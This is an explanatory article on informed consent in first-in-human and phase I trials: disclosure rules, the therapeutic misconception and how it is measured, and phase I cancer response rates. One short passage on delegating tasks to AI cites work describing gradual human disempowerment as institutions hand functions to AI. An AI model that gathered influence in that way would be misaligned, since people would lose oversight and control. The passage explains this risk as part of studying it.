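# Consent to unknown outcomes: first-in-human trials, the therapeutic misconception and delegation to AI

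## What does consent to research require, and what happens to it when nobody knows the outcome?

Informed consent is voluntary permission from a capable person who has received and understood the information that matters to the decision. Research ethics requires it for almost every study on people. This requirement is hard to meet when the researchers themselves do not know what will happen, as is normally the case in a first-in-human trial, which gives an intervention to people for the first time. Other medical research involves the same uncertainty to a lesser degree, because its purpose is to find out what is not yet known. Another difficulty is that many participants mistake a trial for treatment planned around their own needs, an error known as the therapeutic misconception.

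### Research and care

A doctor who treats a patient for high blood pressure prescribes a drug, then adjusts the dose or tries something else depending on how the patient is doing. A researcher who tests a blood pressure drug follows a protocol, a written plan that fixes in advance who gets the drug, at what dose and for how long. If the staff changed doses freely to suit each patient, they would have trouble working out what the drug had done. The protocol may also assign patients at random to the drug or to a placebo (an inactive imitation), keep both doctor and patient from knowing which one the patient is getting, and require blood samples that contribute nothing to the patient's own treatment.

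The standard American definitions of practice and research come from *The Belmont Report*, written by a national commission on research ethics and published by the US government in 1979. The commission defined practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and contributes to "generalizable knowledge". Newness alone does not make a procedure research. A surgeon who improvises an operation to save one patient is still practising medicine, although the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally researched early on. An activity that includes any element of research requires review, even if it is also practice.

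The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, gives its current advice on explaining this to patients in *Guidance for IRBs, clinical investigators, and sponsors* (2023). IRBs, or institutional review boards, are the American ethics boards that must approve research on people before it starts. The FDA recommends that investigators describe the care the patient would probably receive outside the study before describing the study itself, so that the differences are clear. Investigators must explain procedures done only for research, and the FDA's examples include dosing set by the protocol instead of adjusted to the patient.

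The line between research and care is less clear for doctors. The World Medical Association, a body of physicians, adopted the *Declaration of Helsinki* in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. Under this international code, the primary purpose of medical research is to generate knowledge, but this purpose can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual participant. Physicians who enrol their own patients must have good reason to believe that taking part will not harm those patients' health. Patients in a trial can therefore expect the research doctor to protect them, but should not expect their treatment to be adapted to their needs the way it is in ordinary care.

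### The parts of valid consent

For consent to be valid, the person must have the capacity to decide, the researchers must disclose the relevant facts, the person must understand them, and the decision must be voluntary.

All four appear in the opening clause of *The Nuremberg Code*, which dates from the 1947 trial of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The clause calls for legal capacity, free choice without force, fraud or duress, and enough knowledge and comprehension to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". Before accepting anyone's agreement, the experimenter must disclose the nature, duration, purpose and method of the experiment, the hazards "reasonably to be expected", and the effects on health that "may possibly come" from taking part. The last two phrases, though in the same sentence, set very different standards. Taken literally, the second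 covers everything that might happen, which nobody could disclose before a first dose. Later American regulations use wording close to the first.

Consent was one of several safeguards in the code from the start. Most of the other nine points bind the experimenter whatever the subject has agreed to. The experiment must build on results from animal experiments. Nobody may conduct it if there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, except perhaps where the experimenting physicians also serve as subjects. There must be facilities to protect the subject against "even remote possibilities" of injury, and the scientist in charge must be ready to stop the experiment.

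The Belmont commission considered two existing standards for how much information to disclose and found both inadequate. Under the first, doctors disclose whatever practitioners in the field usually disclose, but research takes place precisely where practitioners have no common understanding. Under the second, they disclose what a reasonable patient would wish to know, but a volunteer who takes on risk without needing the treatment may wish to know considerably more. The commission suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard, which requires enough information for people to decide whether to take part, knowing that the procedure is neither necessary for their care "nor perhaps fully understood". Volunteers therefore have to know that the researchers themselves may not fully understand the procedure.

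The commission also made investigators responsible for checking that participants understand, if necessary with a spoken or written test, and held that this duty grows with the seriousness of the risk. It distinguished two threats to voluntariness: coercion, which involves an overt threat of harm, and undue influence, which involves an excessive or improper offer. People with limited capacity still take part in the decision as far as they can, while someone else gives permission on their behalf.

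The Declaration of Helsinki contains the same elements and adds more procedure. Participants must receive the information in plain language, and they may refuse or withdraw at any time without reprisal. If a patient depends on the doctor who runs the study, an independent person must seek the consent. Researchers always remain responsible for protecting participants, even those who have consented, so signing a consent form does not make participants responsible for unknown risks.

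### What an American consent form must contain

The most detailed list of disclosures is in the Common Rule, the policy on human research that US federal departments share. It applies to research that those departments conduct, support or regulate. On its page *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects ('Common Rule')*, the Department of Health and Human Services describes the American system as heavily influenced by the Belmont Report. The text in force in June 2026 stands in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the eCFR, under the heading *Protection of Human Subjects*. Section 46.116 of Title 45 contains nine basic elements:

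1. a statement that the study involves research, with its purposes, procedures and expected duration, and a note of which procedures are experimental;
2. any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts;
3. any benefits, to the participant or to others, that one may reasonably expect;
4. appropriate alternative treatments, if there are any;
5. how far the researchers will keep records confidential;
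6. for research with more than minimal risk, whether compensation and medical treatment are available after an injury;
7. whom to contact with questions or after an injury;
8. a statement that taking part is voluntary, and that the participant may refuse or stop without penalty;
9. for studies that collect identifiable information or samples, whether researchers might reuse them later with the identifying details removed.

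Another nine elements apply only "when appropriate". The first is a statement that the treatment or procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable". Others include the extra costs of taking part, the consequences of withdrawing, the approximate number of participants, and a promise to pass on significant new findings.

The second basic element and this additional one together cover all possible harm. The investigator must describe foreseeable risks to the participant, but for unforeseeable risks must give at most a sentence saying that they may exist. The participant learns from that sentence that the list of risks is incomplete. But the same sentence would apply to a drug with one small gap in its testing and to a drug about which researchers know next to nothing, so on its own it does little to help the participant tell them apart.

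The FDA has the same sentence in its regulations but goes somewhat further in its guidance. If a drug's long-term safety studies are unfinished, investigators should explain that researchers have not completed studies that might identify risks, such as whether the drug causes cancer or birth defects. This disclosure is better because it tells participants why the risks are unknown and gives them some idea of how much is unknown.

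### One drug, three states of knowledge

In a hypothetical case, thousands of people have taken an arthritis pill and about 5 in every 100 had nausea, so the probability of nausea is known. Nobody can tell the next patient whether they will have it, but the patient can still give full consent. The doctor can describe the harm, its severity and its frequency, and the patient can weigh these against the expected relief.

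Several years earlier, only laboratory animals had received the pill, and some on high doses developed liver damage. The researchers can name liver damage as a possible outcome in people, explain how serious it would be and discuss whether it could be reversed, but they cannot reliably estimate how often it would happen. The Belmont commission noted that talk of "small" or "high" risk usually combines the chance of a harm with its severity; here the volunteer learns only the severity. A volunteer can still decide that liver damage is unacceptable at any odds, but cannot compare the odds with those of another drug. This situation is less unusual than it may sound, since the commission expected quantitative techniques to be available for the scrutiny of research protocols "only on rare occasions".

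Suppose, finally, that the pill destroys the sense of smell in a few people, and that nothing in its chemistry or in the animal results has led anyone to suspect this. No consent form can mention it. The researchers can describe only the limits of their knowledge: how many people have taken the pill and for how long, which studies nobody has done yet, and that harms not listed on the form may occur. Because the volunteer has no specific outcome to picture, they have to understand instead how little evidence supports the form's list of possible harms.

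The liver damage and the lost sense of smell are both cases of deep uncertainty, a state in which nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes or even list them all. A real drug usually has harms in all three states. The FDA guidance has wording for each: the probability of a risk where data exist, the unfinished cancer studies, and the statement about unforeseeable risks.

Much of consent does not depend on predicting the outcome. However little researchers know about it, they can check that a person is able to decide and is not under pressure, and they can disclose the study's purpose, its procedures and the alternatives to taking part. A promise to pay for treatment is especially important because it can cover harms that nobody predicted. The Declaration of Helsinki requires appropriate compensation and treatment for participants harmed by the research. The Common Rule requires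 only an explanation of whether compensation or treatment is available, and the FDA offers model wording for a hospital that will not pay.

Volunteers also keep the formal right to withdraw. This protects them well against a harm that builds up slowly over months of tablets, but hardly at all against one caused by a single injection, because leaving the trial doesn't undo the dose. Ethicists dispute whether what remains in the third state is enough for valid consent.

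### Trial phases

Drug testing proceeds in phases, which gradually reveal a drug's harms. Before the first phase, a developer must send the FDA its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, study plans and any earlier results in humans. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the agency's reviewers then have 30 days to respond. They rarely impose a "clinical hold", but they can do so if, for instance, the risk is unreasonable, the materials for volunteers are misleading, or the application has too little information about risk.

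The table gives the FDA's typical figures, and its last column shows the chance that at least one participant experiences a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users. This chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the proportion of users affected and *n* is the number of participants. The calculation assumes that every participant gets the drug and that the harm appears during the study.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on | Chance of seeing the harm |
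|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% | 2% to 10% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Effectiveness, side effects | About 33% | 26% with 300 people |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, most of the safety data | 25% to 30% | 26% to 95% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Continued safety monitoring | n/a | Above 95% with 3,000 people |

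Multiplying the shares suggests that roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. People in phase 1 therefore take a drug when its risks are least known and when it will most likely never become a treatment. Most of these studies use healthy volunteers, who have no medical benefit to hope for, but cancer drugs are given to patients who have that cancer. The main purpose of a phase 1 trial is to find a safe dose. It is not always a first-in-human trial, because the drug may already have been given to people, for example in another combination.

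### The ethics board

An ethics board should judge the risk of any of these trials before anyone is invited to take part. Under section 46.111 of the Common Rule, the board may approve a study only if its design minimizes risks and the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The board must also find that the selection of participants is fair, that the study provides for monitoring safety data where appropriate, and that the investigators will seek consent. Consent is only one of these requirements, so the board cannot approve a study whose risks it finds unreasonable, even if people are willing to volunteer.

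This order makes sense when outcomes are uncertain. A volunteer who is told that a risk is "small" can't easily check that, but a board can demand the animal data. The Belmont commission wanted reviewers to require an explicit method for assessing risks, especially where investigators fall back on vague categories such as "slight", and to check the investigators' estimates against known facts and other studies.

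The board knows no more than the volunteer about harms that nobody has imagined. The Declaration of Helsinki requires an assessment of "predictable" risks, and it bars researchers from starting unless they are confident that the risks "have been adequately assessed and can be satisfactorily managed". Before a first dose, managing risks matters more than assessing them, because researchers cannot assess an unimagined harm but can watch for trouble and prepare to treat it. For the same reason, boards keep some power after a study begins. Under the Common Rule, they may suspend or end their approval when research has led to unexpected serious harm.

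The Common Rule also directs boards to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A board therefore judges what may happen to people in the study, but not what a successful drug may later do to society.

People who delegate work to AI systems face a related problem, because nobody can list all the consequences in advance. Even if an AI system has intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, the principal may not know what will follow from handing the task over. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a large-scale example, in which humans slowly lose influence as people and institutions hand more functions to AI. This could happen without any single transformative advance in the technology.

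## What is the therapeutic misconception, and how is it measured?

People can read and sign a complete consent form and still believe that the researchers will choose whichever treatment is best for each patient. In 1982, Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named this belief the therapeutic misconception, after finding it in many of the patients they interviewed about consent to psychiatric research.

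### The psychiatric interviews

The patients had joined trials with random assignment, placebos and double-blind procedures, under which neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting which treatment. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* reports a 2021 lecture in which Appelbaum described one of the interviews. A 25-year-old woman with a college education had joined a comparison of two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew that the researchers wanted to find out which treatment worked best, and without prompting she described the three groups, the random assignment and the blinding. When the interviewer asked how the researchers would select her medication, she said she had no idea, but "I hope it isn't by chance", and she supposed that each person would probably get the medication they needed. She correctly defined "random" as a kind of lottery, but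 after wondering aloud whether this study used such a procedure, she concluded that it did not.

A quiz on the consent form would not have caught this mistake. Consent researchers distinguish understanding, or grasping the facts, from appreciation, or grasping what those facts mean for oneself. The woman understood most of the facts but did not appreciate what they meant for her.

*False hopes and best data* (1987), by Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, brought the idea to a wider audience in bioethics. According to Psychiatric News, their survey of 88 participants in psychiatric research found that 60% did not know that treatments were assigned at random, and 40% expected the researchers to assign them according to clinical need. Half believed that their dose would be adjusted to suit them, and 44% did not realize that they might get an inactive placebo. At least 20% of the participants therefore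 did not know about the random assignment but did not hold the false belief that treatments would be assigned by need.

The misconception can distort a decision even if the person knows every side effect of the drug. Someone who expects individual care will not think to ask what happens if the fixed dose is too low for them, or which other medicines the protocol forbids. *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2004) found that only 13.5% of the trial participants interviewed could name a disadvantage that came from the research design.

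### A definition, after 25 years

For a long time researchers measured the therapeutic misconception without agreeing on what it was. A group of them met at the University of North Carolina in 2005 to agree on a definition. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) describes the result. The group had tried out a test question: is the purpose of a study to help only the patients in it, only future patients, or both? Everyone agreed that "only the patients in it" was wrong, but they disagreed about which of the other answers was right. Some held that a trial exists to serve science and future patients, and that any help to participants is a side effect. Others thought that helping participants could be a legitimate additional purpose, for example when a doctor sees the experimental drug as a reasonable option for the patient as well as something to learn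 about.

If the experts could not agree on the answer, they could hardly mark participants down for choosing the wrong one. They therefore settled on a definition that both camps could accept. A person has the therapeutic misconception if they fail to see that what defines clinical research is its aim of producing generalizable knowledge, whether or not participants may also benefit. Henderson and colleagues added five draft dimensions, or things that a participant should understand:

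- the study exists to answer a scientific question that may help future patients;
- some procedures may serve only the research;
- doctors often know less about the risks and benefits of the treatment under study than about those of standard treatment;
- a strict protocol usually fixes the dose, the schedule and the use of other medicines;
- the clinician is also an investigator.

Henderson and colleagues left overestimating the benefit off the list. They accepted that the misconception often leads people to expect too much, but argued that a person can expect too much while knowing exactly what research is for. They also worded the definition so that it could apply to researchers and members of ethics boards. They had some reason to do so, because 20% of the oncologists in an earlier survey thought that the main societal purpose of trials was to ensure state-of-the-art therapy for participants.

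### Misestimation and optimism

In 2003, Sam Horng and Christine Grady distinguished misconception, misestimation and optimism. Lynn Jansen and colleagues later studied a fourth idea, unrealistic optimism, in *Unrealistic optimism in early-phase oncology trials* (2011). The example sentences in the table are invented, and all concern a drug that helps 1 patient in 20.

| Term | Where the error lies | What a participant might say |
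|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic misconception | What research is for, or how it works | "The doctors will put me in whichever group is best for me." |
| Therapeutic misestimation | The size or likelihood of benefit or harm | "I know it's an experiment, but it works for about half the people who try it." |
| Therapeutic optimism | There need not be one | "The odds are poor, and I'm hoping to be lucky." |
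| Unrealistic optimism | One's own chances compared with other people's | "It helps 1 in 20 of us, and I'm likelier than the rest to be that one." |

Horng and Grady considered the misconception always an ethical problem, because the person has mistaken one kind of activity for another. They thought a misestimation matters only if it is large enough and bears on something the person cares about. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) illustrates this with a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips. The same error might matter little to another patient. It is harder to see why the misconception should always matter more than a misestimation. A patient who wrongly thinks a doctor can adjust the dose may have lost very little if the doctor would have chosen the fixed dose anyway, whereas the violinist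 may lose a career.

The categories overlap in practice. A woman who can define "random" but does not believe it applies to her is mistaken about the trial's method, which suggests misconception, but she also seems to be making an exception of herself, which looks more like unrealistic optimism. *Therapeutic Misperceptions in Early-Phase Cancer Trials* proposes replacing the separate categories with a continuum from failures of understanding to failures of appreciation. The two ends probably need different remedies. A clearer explanation may help someone who has never heard of random assignment, but it may do nothing for someone who can already recite it, and there is little research on what would. Counting cases still requires a cut-off on the continuum, and the choice of cut-off greatly affects the numbers.

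### How common is it?

Some researchers objected to the early findings because they expected such confusion in psychiatric patients. An interview study that Appelbaum, Lidz and Thomas Grisso published in 2004 covered a much wider range of people, with 225 volunteers for 44 studies of asthma, cancer, heart disease, depression and other conditions. *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) describes the interviews, which usually took place on the day the volunteers consented and lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Interviewers asked, among other things, whether the project was meant to help people in the future or the individual participants, how the researchers would decide who got the study drug, and whether anyone could change the treatment if a change seemed likely to help.

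Coders then searched each transcript for two beliefs. One was that the person's own needs would determine their group or dose, even though the protocol did not allow this. The other was an unreasonable belief that they would benefit, in a way that was medically impossible or that the study's methods ruled out. If the consent form promised no benefit and the volunteer expected one, the coders considered this a good indication of an unreasonable belief.

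Dunn, Palmer and colleagues (2006) summarized the results in *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument*. Of the 225 people, 31% held inaccurate beliefs about individualized treatment, 51% held unreasonable beliefs about benefit, and 62% held one or both. People who were older, had less education or rated their own health as worse were more likely to hold one or both kinds of belief.

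This figure represents 139 people, of whom 46 held both beliefs. By subtraction, about 69 of the 139, or half, qualified only because of what they believed about benefit, and Henderson and colleagues would not count an inflated hope of benefit as a misconception in itself. The coding rules also raised the count, because any clear evidence of a false belief was enough, even if the same person had correctly described the random assignment a few minutes earlier. There is a case for this rule, since the 25-year-old woman did exactly that.

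Grisso noted that a study's protocol, its consent form and the researchers' spoken explanation often disagreed. The coders used the form as their standard because nobody had recorded the conversations, so some volunteers coded as having a misconception may have been accurately repeating what staff had told them. However, the rate could be too low for the general population, because the volunteers had on average 14 years of schooling and the misconception is more common among people with less.

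Because long interviews are expensive, Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012) developed a questionnaire in *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*. They recruited 220 people from trials at four American medical centres. Each person rated their agreement with 28 statements and gave an interview, which served as the standard of comparison. The researchers then used statistical analysis to narrow these to 10 statements in three groups, on individualization, benefit and the purpose of the study. One statement is that a researcher's most important task is to make sure the study helps the people in it. Total scores run from 10 to 50, with higher scores indicating more misconception.

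In the interviews, 101 people (50.5%, which implies about 200 usable interviews) showed some sign of misconception. According to Psychiatric News, 35% had misconceptions about benefit, 24.5% about individualization and 15% about the purpose of research. Misunderstanding the purpose is the core of the 2007 definition, but it was the least common of the three errors. The overall rate of misconception was more than three times as high.

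The questionnaire agreed only moderately with the interviews. A randomly chosen person with the misconception would score higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of mistake, the scale identified 72% of the people with the misconception and correctly cleared 61% of those without it. Among 200 people like those in the study, it would flag about 73 correctly and 39 wrongly, so about a third of those flagged would not have the misconception according to the interviews. Appelbaum and colleagues accepted that the scale could not diagnose individuals. It can help researchers compare groups or decide who should get a further explanation.

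In a shorter test, the share of people classed as having the misconception depended heavily on the cut-off. Dunn and colleagues described an imaginary placebo-controlled trial to 87 people aged 50 or over with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, then gave them six true-or-false statements about individualized treatment. The researchers classed the 69% who got at least one answer wrong as having some misconception. But two-thirds of the participants got at least four answers right, so requiring three wrong answers instead of one would have lowered the figure to about a third. People also did worse on the false statements, which suggests that some of them tended to agree with whatever they heard. This probably does not explain the whole result, because when the researchers asked 21 participants follow-up questions, they found real confusion behind the wrong answers.

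Scott Kim, another researcher on consent, thinks the experts are often the ones who misunderstand. *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* (2013), a news report on Kim's work, describes a study in which most participants wanted a medical benefit, especially if they had no other treatment left, but understood the odds of random assignment and appreciated that these applied to them. A participant who says "I joined because this could help me" may be describing a motive, but an interviewer who doesn't ask a follow-up question can easily record it as a false belief.

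A large minority of trial participants, and in some samples a majority, seem to misunderstand something important about how research differs from care. The rates of 62%, 50.5% and 69% measure different things, so averaging them or reading a trend into them would be a mistake.

### Where the belief comes from

Most people learn from years of ordinary care to expect a doctor to try to help them. Grisso suggested that volunteers carry this expectation into research. A research visit does little to change the expectation, because the visit also takes place in a clinic, with a doctor who asks about symptoms and hands over pills. People therefore tend to interpret what they hear about a trial in terms of their own illness and its treatment.

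The way researchers talk can reinforce the habit. Psychiatric News reported examples from Appelbaum, including trials with the acronyms BEST, MAGIC, MIRACL and PROVED, and investigators who avoid the word "experiment" when inviting patients to join one. Appelbaum believed that deliberate deception was rare or absent. Some investigators may share the misconception, as the survey of oncologists suggests. *Consent forms and the therapeutic misconception* (King, Henderson and colleagues, 2005) examined the researchers' contribution by studying the written forms rather than the participants.

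Trust is another likely cause, which is a problem because good researchers earn it. *Community perceptions, trust, and experiences of malaria clinical research and participation* (Adhikari, Dysoley and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 40 people in a remote district of Cambodia, 19 of whom had taken part in malaria trials. The research clinic stands in the grounds of the district health centre, and village health workers refer malaria patients to it. Interviewees saw the clinic as a specialized malaria treatment centre and praised its staff as caring and thorough. Some described the trials as routine treatment.

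Much of what they believed was probably true. The ordinary health centre was short of staff and equipment, and every group in the three trials received antimalarial drugs, so taking part may well have been the best care available. But they were mistaken about the clinic's purpose. Adhikari and colleagues warned that ethical research practices can unintentionally encourage misplaced trust. The praise may be somewhat inflated, since the two interviewers worked for the research unit and held the interviews at its clinic.

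Peng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Caregiver decision-making on pediatric research participation in congenital heart disease*, found a similar pattern among 22 parents and other caregivers at a hospital in western China. The researchers judged that four of them misunderstood the goal of research. When discussing an extra blood draw for research, all four said they would go by the doctor's advice or authority, and the researchers recorded this answer from none of the others. Four people are too few to establish a cause, but this is what one would expect if deference to doctors contributes to the misconception.

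The same study shows how loosely researchers can use the term. Only six of the 22 caregivers had an entry in the "therapeutic misconception" column that clearly involved confusing research with treatment. Other entries include severe anxiety before surgery, an expectation of economic gain and, for a mother who refused to take part, "sees research as experimentation", which is a correct view of research. Peng and colleagues did describe the column as a qualitative profile and not a formal classification.

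The evidence that hope causes the misconception is weaker, although hope is the cause people most often suspect. Stinissen, Kools and colleagues (2025), in *The participants' perspective on facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy trials in The Netherlands*, interviewed 13 people with an inherited muscle-wasting disease that no drug can slow. They had strong reasons to hope, and some said that self-interest was their main motive, yet they clearly distinguished what they hoped for from what they expected. Those in the placebo-controlled trial knew that they had a 50% chance of getting the placebo and understood why the trial needed one. They had learned about the drug from patient conferences and webinars as well as from the consent form and a trial doctor. They also knew when they joined that everyone could take the real drug after 48 weeks, which made the placebo easier to accept. The sample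 is small, and some of the 13 were recalling expectations from about four years earlier. Still, together with Kim's findings, the study suggests that well-informed people can have strong hopes without having the misconception.

### Can researchers correct it?

If people misunderstand trials because they see them through their own illness, offering them another way to see a trial before they hear its details may help. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) tested this approach, which they called scientific reframing, in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*. They asked 154 patients with heart disease, cancer, depression, diabetes or high blood pressure to consider an imaginary trial for their own condition. Everyone watched a narrated consent presentation. About half, chosen at random, first watched a 12-minute slideshow on why trials work as they do.

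The slideshow explained that researchers run a trial because they do not know which treatment is better. It also explained why researchers must assign treatments at random, why the protocol limits doses and additional medicines, and why neither patient nor doctor may know which treatment the patient is getting. It said that all these features exist to make the results valid, not to improve anyone's care. Ordinary consent forms usually give the rules without the reasons, which makes it easier for a patient to assume that an exception is possible.

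On the 10-to-50 scale, patients who saw the slideshow scored 24.9 on average, against 30.9 for the others. The difference of 6 points corresponds to changing two or three answers from wrong to right. However, the paper's abstract gives the lower score as 26.4, which would make the difference 4.5 points, slightly less than the 5 that Christopher and colleagues had set in advance as meaningful. The slideshow group also happened to include more college graduates, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for education. By either figure, the slideshow reduced the misconception, but a good deal of it remained.

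Many investigators fear that patients who understand research will refuse to join it. About 52% of the slideshow group said they would take part, compared with 56% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But with so few people, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 12, so it does not rule out a real loss of volunteers. More reassuringly, the average misconception score was almost the same among patients who were willing to join (27.9) and those who were unwilling (27.8), so the misconception did not explain willingness to join in this experiment. It is still unknown whether the same holds for sick people deciding about a real trial.

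### Is the concept a way of overruling patients?

Critics object that ethics boards and researchers can use the label "therapeutic misconception" to dismiss choices they dislike. The argument came up again in 2026, when Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Western University in Canada, called for terminally ill patients to have more authority over the risks they take in research. According to Pearce, Min-Fu Tsan replied that the whole proposal rested on a therapeutic misconception.

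Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, rejected this as a misuse of the term. Pearce argued that the misconception is an error participants make, and that a policy proposal describing trials as research with uncertain outcomes does not contain it. Some trials do benefit participants, particularly in cancer, and for a dying patient with no other option, the line between research and last-resort therapy is blurred in practice. Pearce cited Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Anita Ho as having shown that the doctrine goes too far when people use it to override autonomy. Pearce considered it clearly paternalistic for an ethics board to treat a patient's own view of a trial as an error to be corrected.

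Part of this is persuasive. Pearce's imagined patient reasons that some chance of getting a drug in a trial is better than no chance outside it. A person can reason this way while understanding random assignment, placebos and fixed doses, and this reasoning involves no misconception under the 2007 definition. A board member who infers confusion from desperation makes the mistake that Kim described.

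Pearce's claim that only participants can have the misconception is less convincing, because Henderson and colleagues deliberately defined it so that researchers and board members could have it too. Pearce also argued that the Right to Try Act would make no sense if it were always a misconception to regard a trial as therapy. But that American law lets some patients seek experimental drugs outside trials, where a doctor can give the drug for the patient's own sake, so one can support such access and still insist that a trial is not therapy.

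The main reply to the charge of paternalism is that correcting a false belief leaves the decision with the patient. Someone who expects the doctor to raise the dose if the drug does not work has misunderstood the trial, and an explanation lets them consider the one actually on offer. Henderson and colleagues noted that withholding such information can wrong people even if the trial does them no physical harm. Appelbaum added the practical concern that participants who discover the truth later are often angry, some have sued, and their families and neighbours may become suspicious of research too.

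This reply does not cover the patient who has heard a good explanation, still holds the false belief and wants to join. Refusing that person does override their choice, and ethicists disagree about whether the misconception makes such consent invalid. The answer probably depends on what the false belief hides. A participant in a trial comparing two effective drugs at standard doses loses little by wrongly thinking that the doctor chose between them. But if the trial requires patients to stop a drug that is working and perhaps take a placebo, the same belief hides the main disadvantage of joining. The Belmont commission held that the duty to check understanding grows with the risk. By that principle, a researcher in the placebo trial should not accept a signature until the patient can say what they might be giving up.

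## How far do phase I cancer patients' expectations exceed their chances?

Judging whether patients have misestimated a benefit requires comparing their estimates with a true figure. Phase I cancer trials provide rough versions of both. Researchers have records of patients' tumours going back to the 1970s, and several teams have asked patients what they expect. The patients usually have advanced cancer that no longer responds to standard treatment, and most hope the drug will help.

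### What happens to the patients

Doctors usually summarize trial results as an objective response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount or disappear. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has the longest series of figures. In the phase I trials it sponsored, the response rate was 4.2% in 1974–1982 and 10.6% in 1991–2002. Those trials mostly tested chemotherapy and included patients with blood cancers as well as solid tumours.

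*Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed the records of 13,847 patients with solid tumours who joined 465 NCI trials between 2000 and 2019. The response rate nearly doubled, from 9.6% to 18.0%. Complete responses, in which the tumours disappear, rose from 2.5% to 4.3%. The table gives the response rates for all patients and for eight common cancers.

| Cancer | 2000–05 | 2006–12 | 2013–19 |
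|---|---|---|---|
| All solid tumours | 9.6% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Bladder | 8.5% | 22.5% | 28.3% |
| Lung | 21.3% | 14.3% | 28.2% |
| Melanoma | 6.7% | 4.2% | 25.6% |
| Kidney | 3.4% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Ovary | 14.6% | 36.4% | 16.7% |
| Breast | 7.9% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| Colon | 7.7% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Pancreas | 1.8% | 5.1% | 1.4% |

Some of these figures come from few patients. The 95% confidence interval for melanoma in 2013–19, for example, runs from 13.5% to 41.2%. But the roughly 20-fold difference between bladder and pancreatic cancer is much too large to be due to chance.

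The response rate was also much higher in trials that combined several drugs (15.8%) than in trials of a single drug (3.5%). Many of the combinations included a drug that the FDA had already approved, so the approved drug may have caused some of the tumor shrinkage. First-in-human trials were underrepresented in the NCI data. For someone about to take a new drug on its own, 3.5% is probably a better guide than 18%. However, some company trials of targeted drugs have had far higher response rates in patients selected by genetic markers.

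Chihara and colleagues had response data for 9,325 of the 13,847 patients. They calculated an overall response rate of 12.2% from those patients. If none of the others responded, the rate would be 8.2%.

Other estimates vary even more, so people on each side of the argument about phase I trials can find a figure that supports them. In a commentary on why estimates range from about 5% to 20%, Prasad (2020) pointed to differences in method, including whether a study counts blood cancers, which respond more often. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* reports response rates among children of 3.2% for solid tumours and 27.9% for blood cancers. Rates can also vary widely between trials for a single disease. *Therapeutic outcome of early-phase clinical trials in multiple myeloma* puts the average phase I response rate for that blood cancer between about 8% and 17%,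 but estimates that the rate in any one trial could be anywhere from 0.8% to 67.6%.

Investigators in the NCI trials judged that treatment may have caused the deaths of 93 patients (0.7%), a rate that did not change significantly over the two decades. Another 1,018 patients died of other causes while on a trial, mostly because their cancer progressed, bringing the total to 8.0%. Serious side effects were much more common than deaths from treatment. For example, about 17% of patients had a severe or life-threatening fall in neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection.

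### What patients expect

*A study of motivations and expectations of patients seen in phase 1* (Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues, 2016) surveyed patients on their first visit to the phase I clinic at the Royal Marsden, a British cancer hospital. Before the consultation, 43% expected their tumour to shrink, 51% did not know what would happen, and one patient out of 384 expected it to grow. After the consultation, 47% expected shrinkage and 41% did not know. The second questionnaire also asked whether patients expected a phase I trial to cure them, and 14% said yes, 37% did not know, and 49% said no. The researchers left this question out of the first questionnaire because they thought it too sensitive to ask before patients had met the oncologist.

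The survey is better evidence that the consultation did little to lower expectations than that it raised them. Of the 396 patients who completed the first questionnaire, only 301 returned the second, and Dolly and colleagues thought most of the missing patients had probably turned out to be too ill for a trial. Losing these patients could have raised the percentage even if nobody changed their mind.

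Patients did learn other things from the consultation. Beforehand, half knew that they would have to visit the hospital every week, and afterwards 93% did. Perhaps the doctors explained the schedule more clearly than the odds, but nobody recorded the conversations. Patients may also have heard the odds and answered hopefully anyway. Learning about the weekly visits did not put them off, since the share willing to join a trial rose from 72% to 84%.

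### Why 47% is not an expected chance

Dolly and colleagues described the 43% of patients who expected their tumors to shrink as more than double the typical response rate of 4% to 20%. This comparison does not show how much patients overestimated their chances, because 43% is the share of patients who gave a particular answer and the response rate is the average chance that a patient will respond to treatment.

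Suppose 100 patients join trials and 10 of them will have their tumors shrink. If every patient puts their own chance at 45%, none will say they expect shrinkage, because each thinks it less likely than not. The survey result is then 0%, although every patient's estimate is more than four times the average chance.

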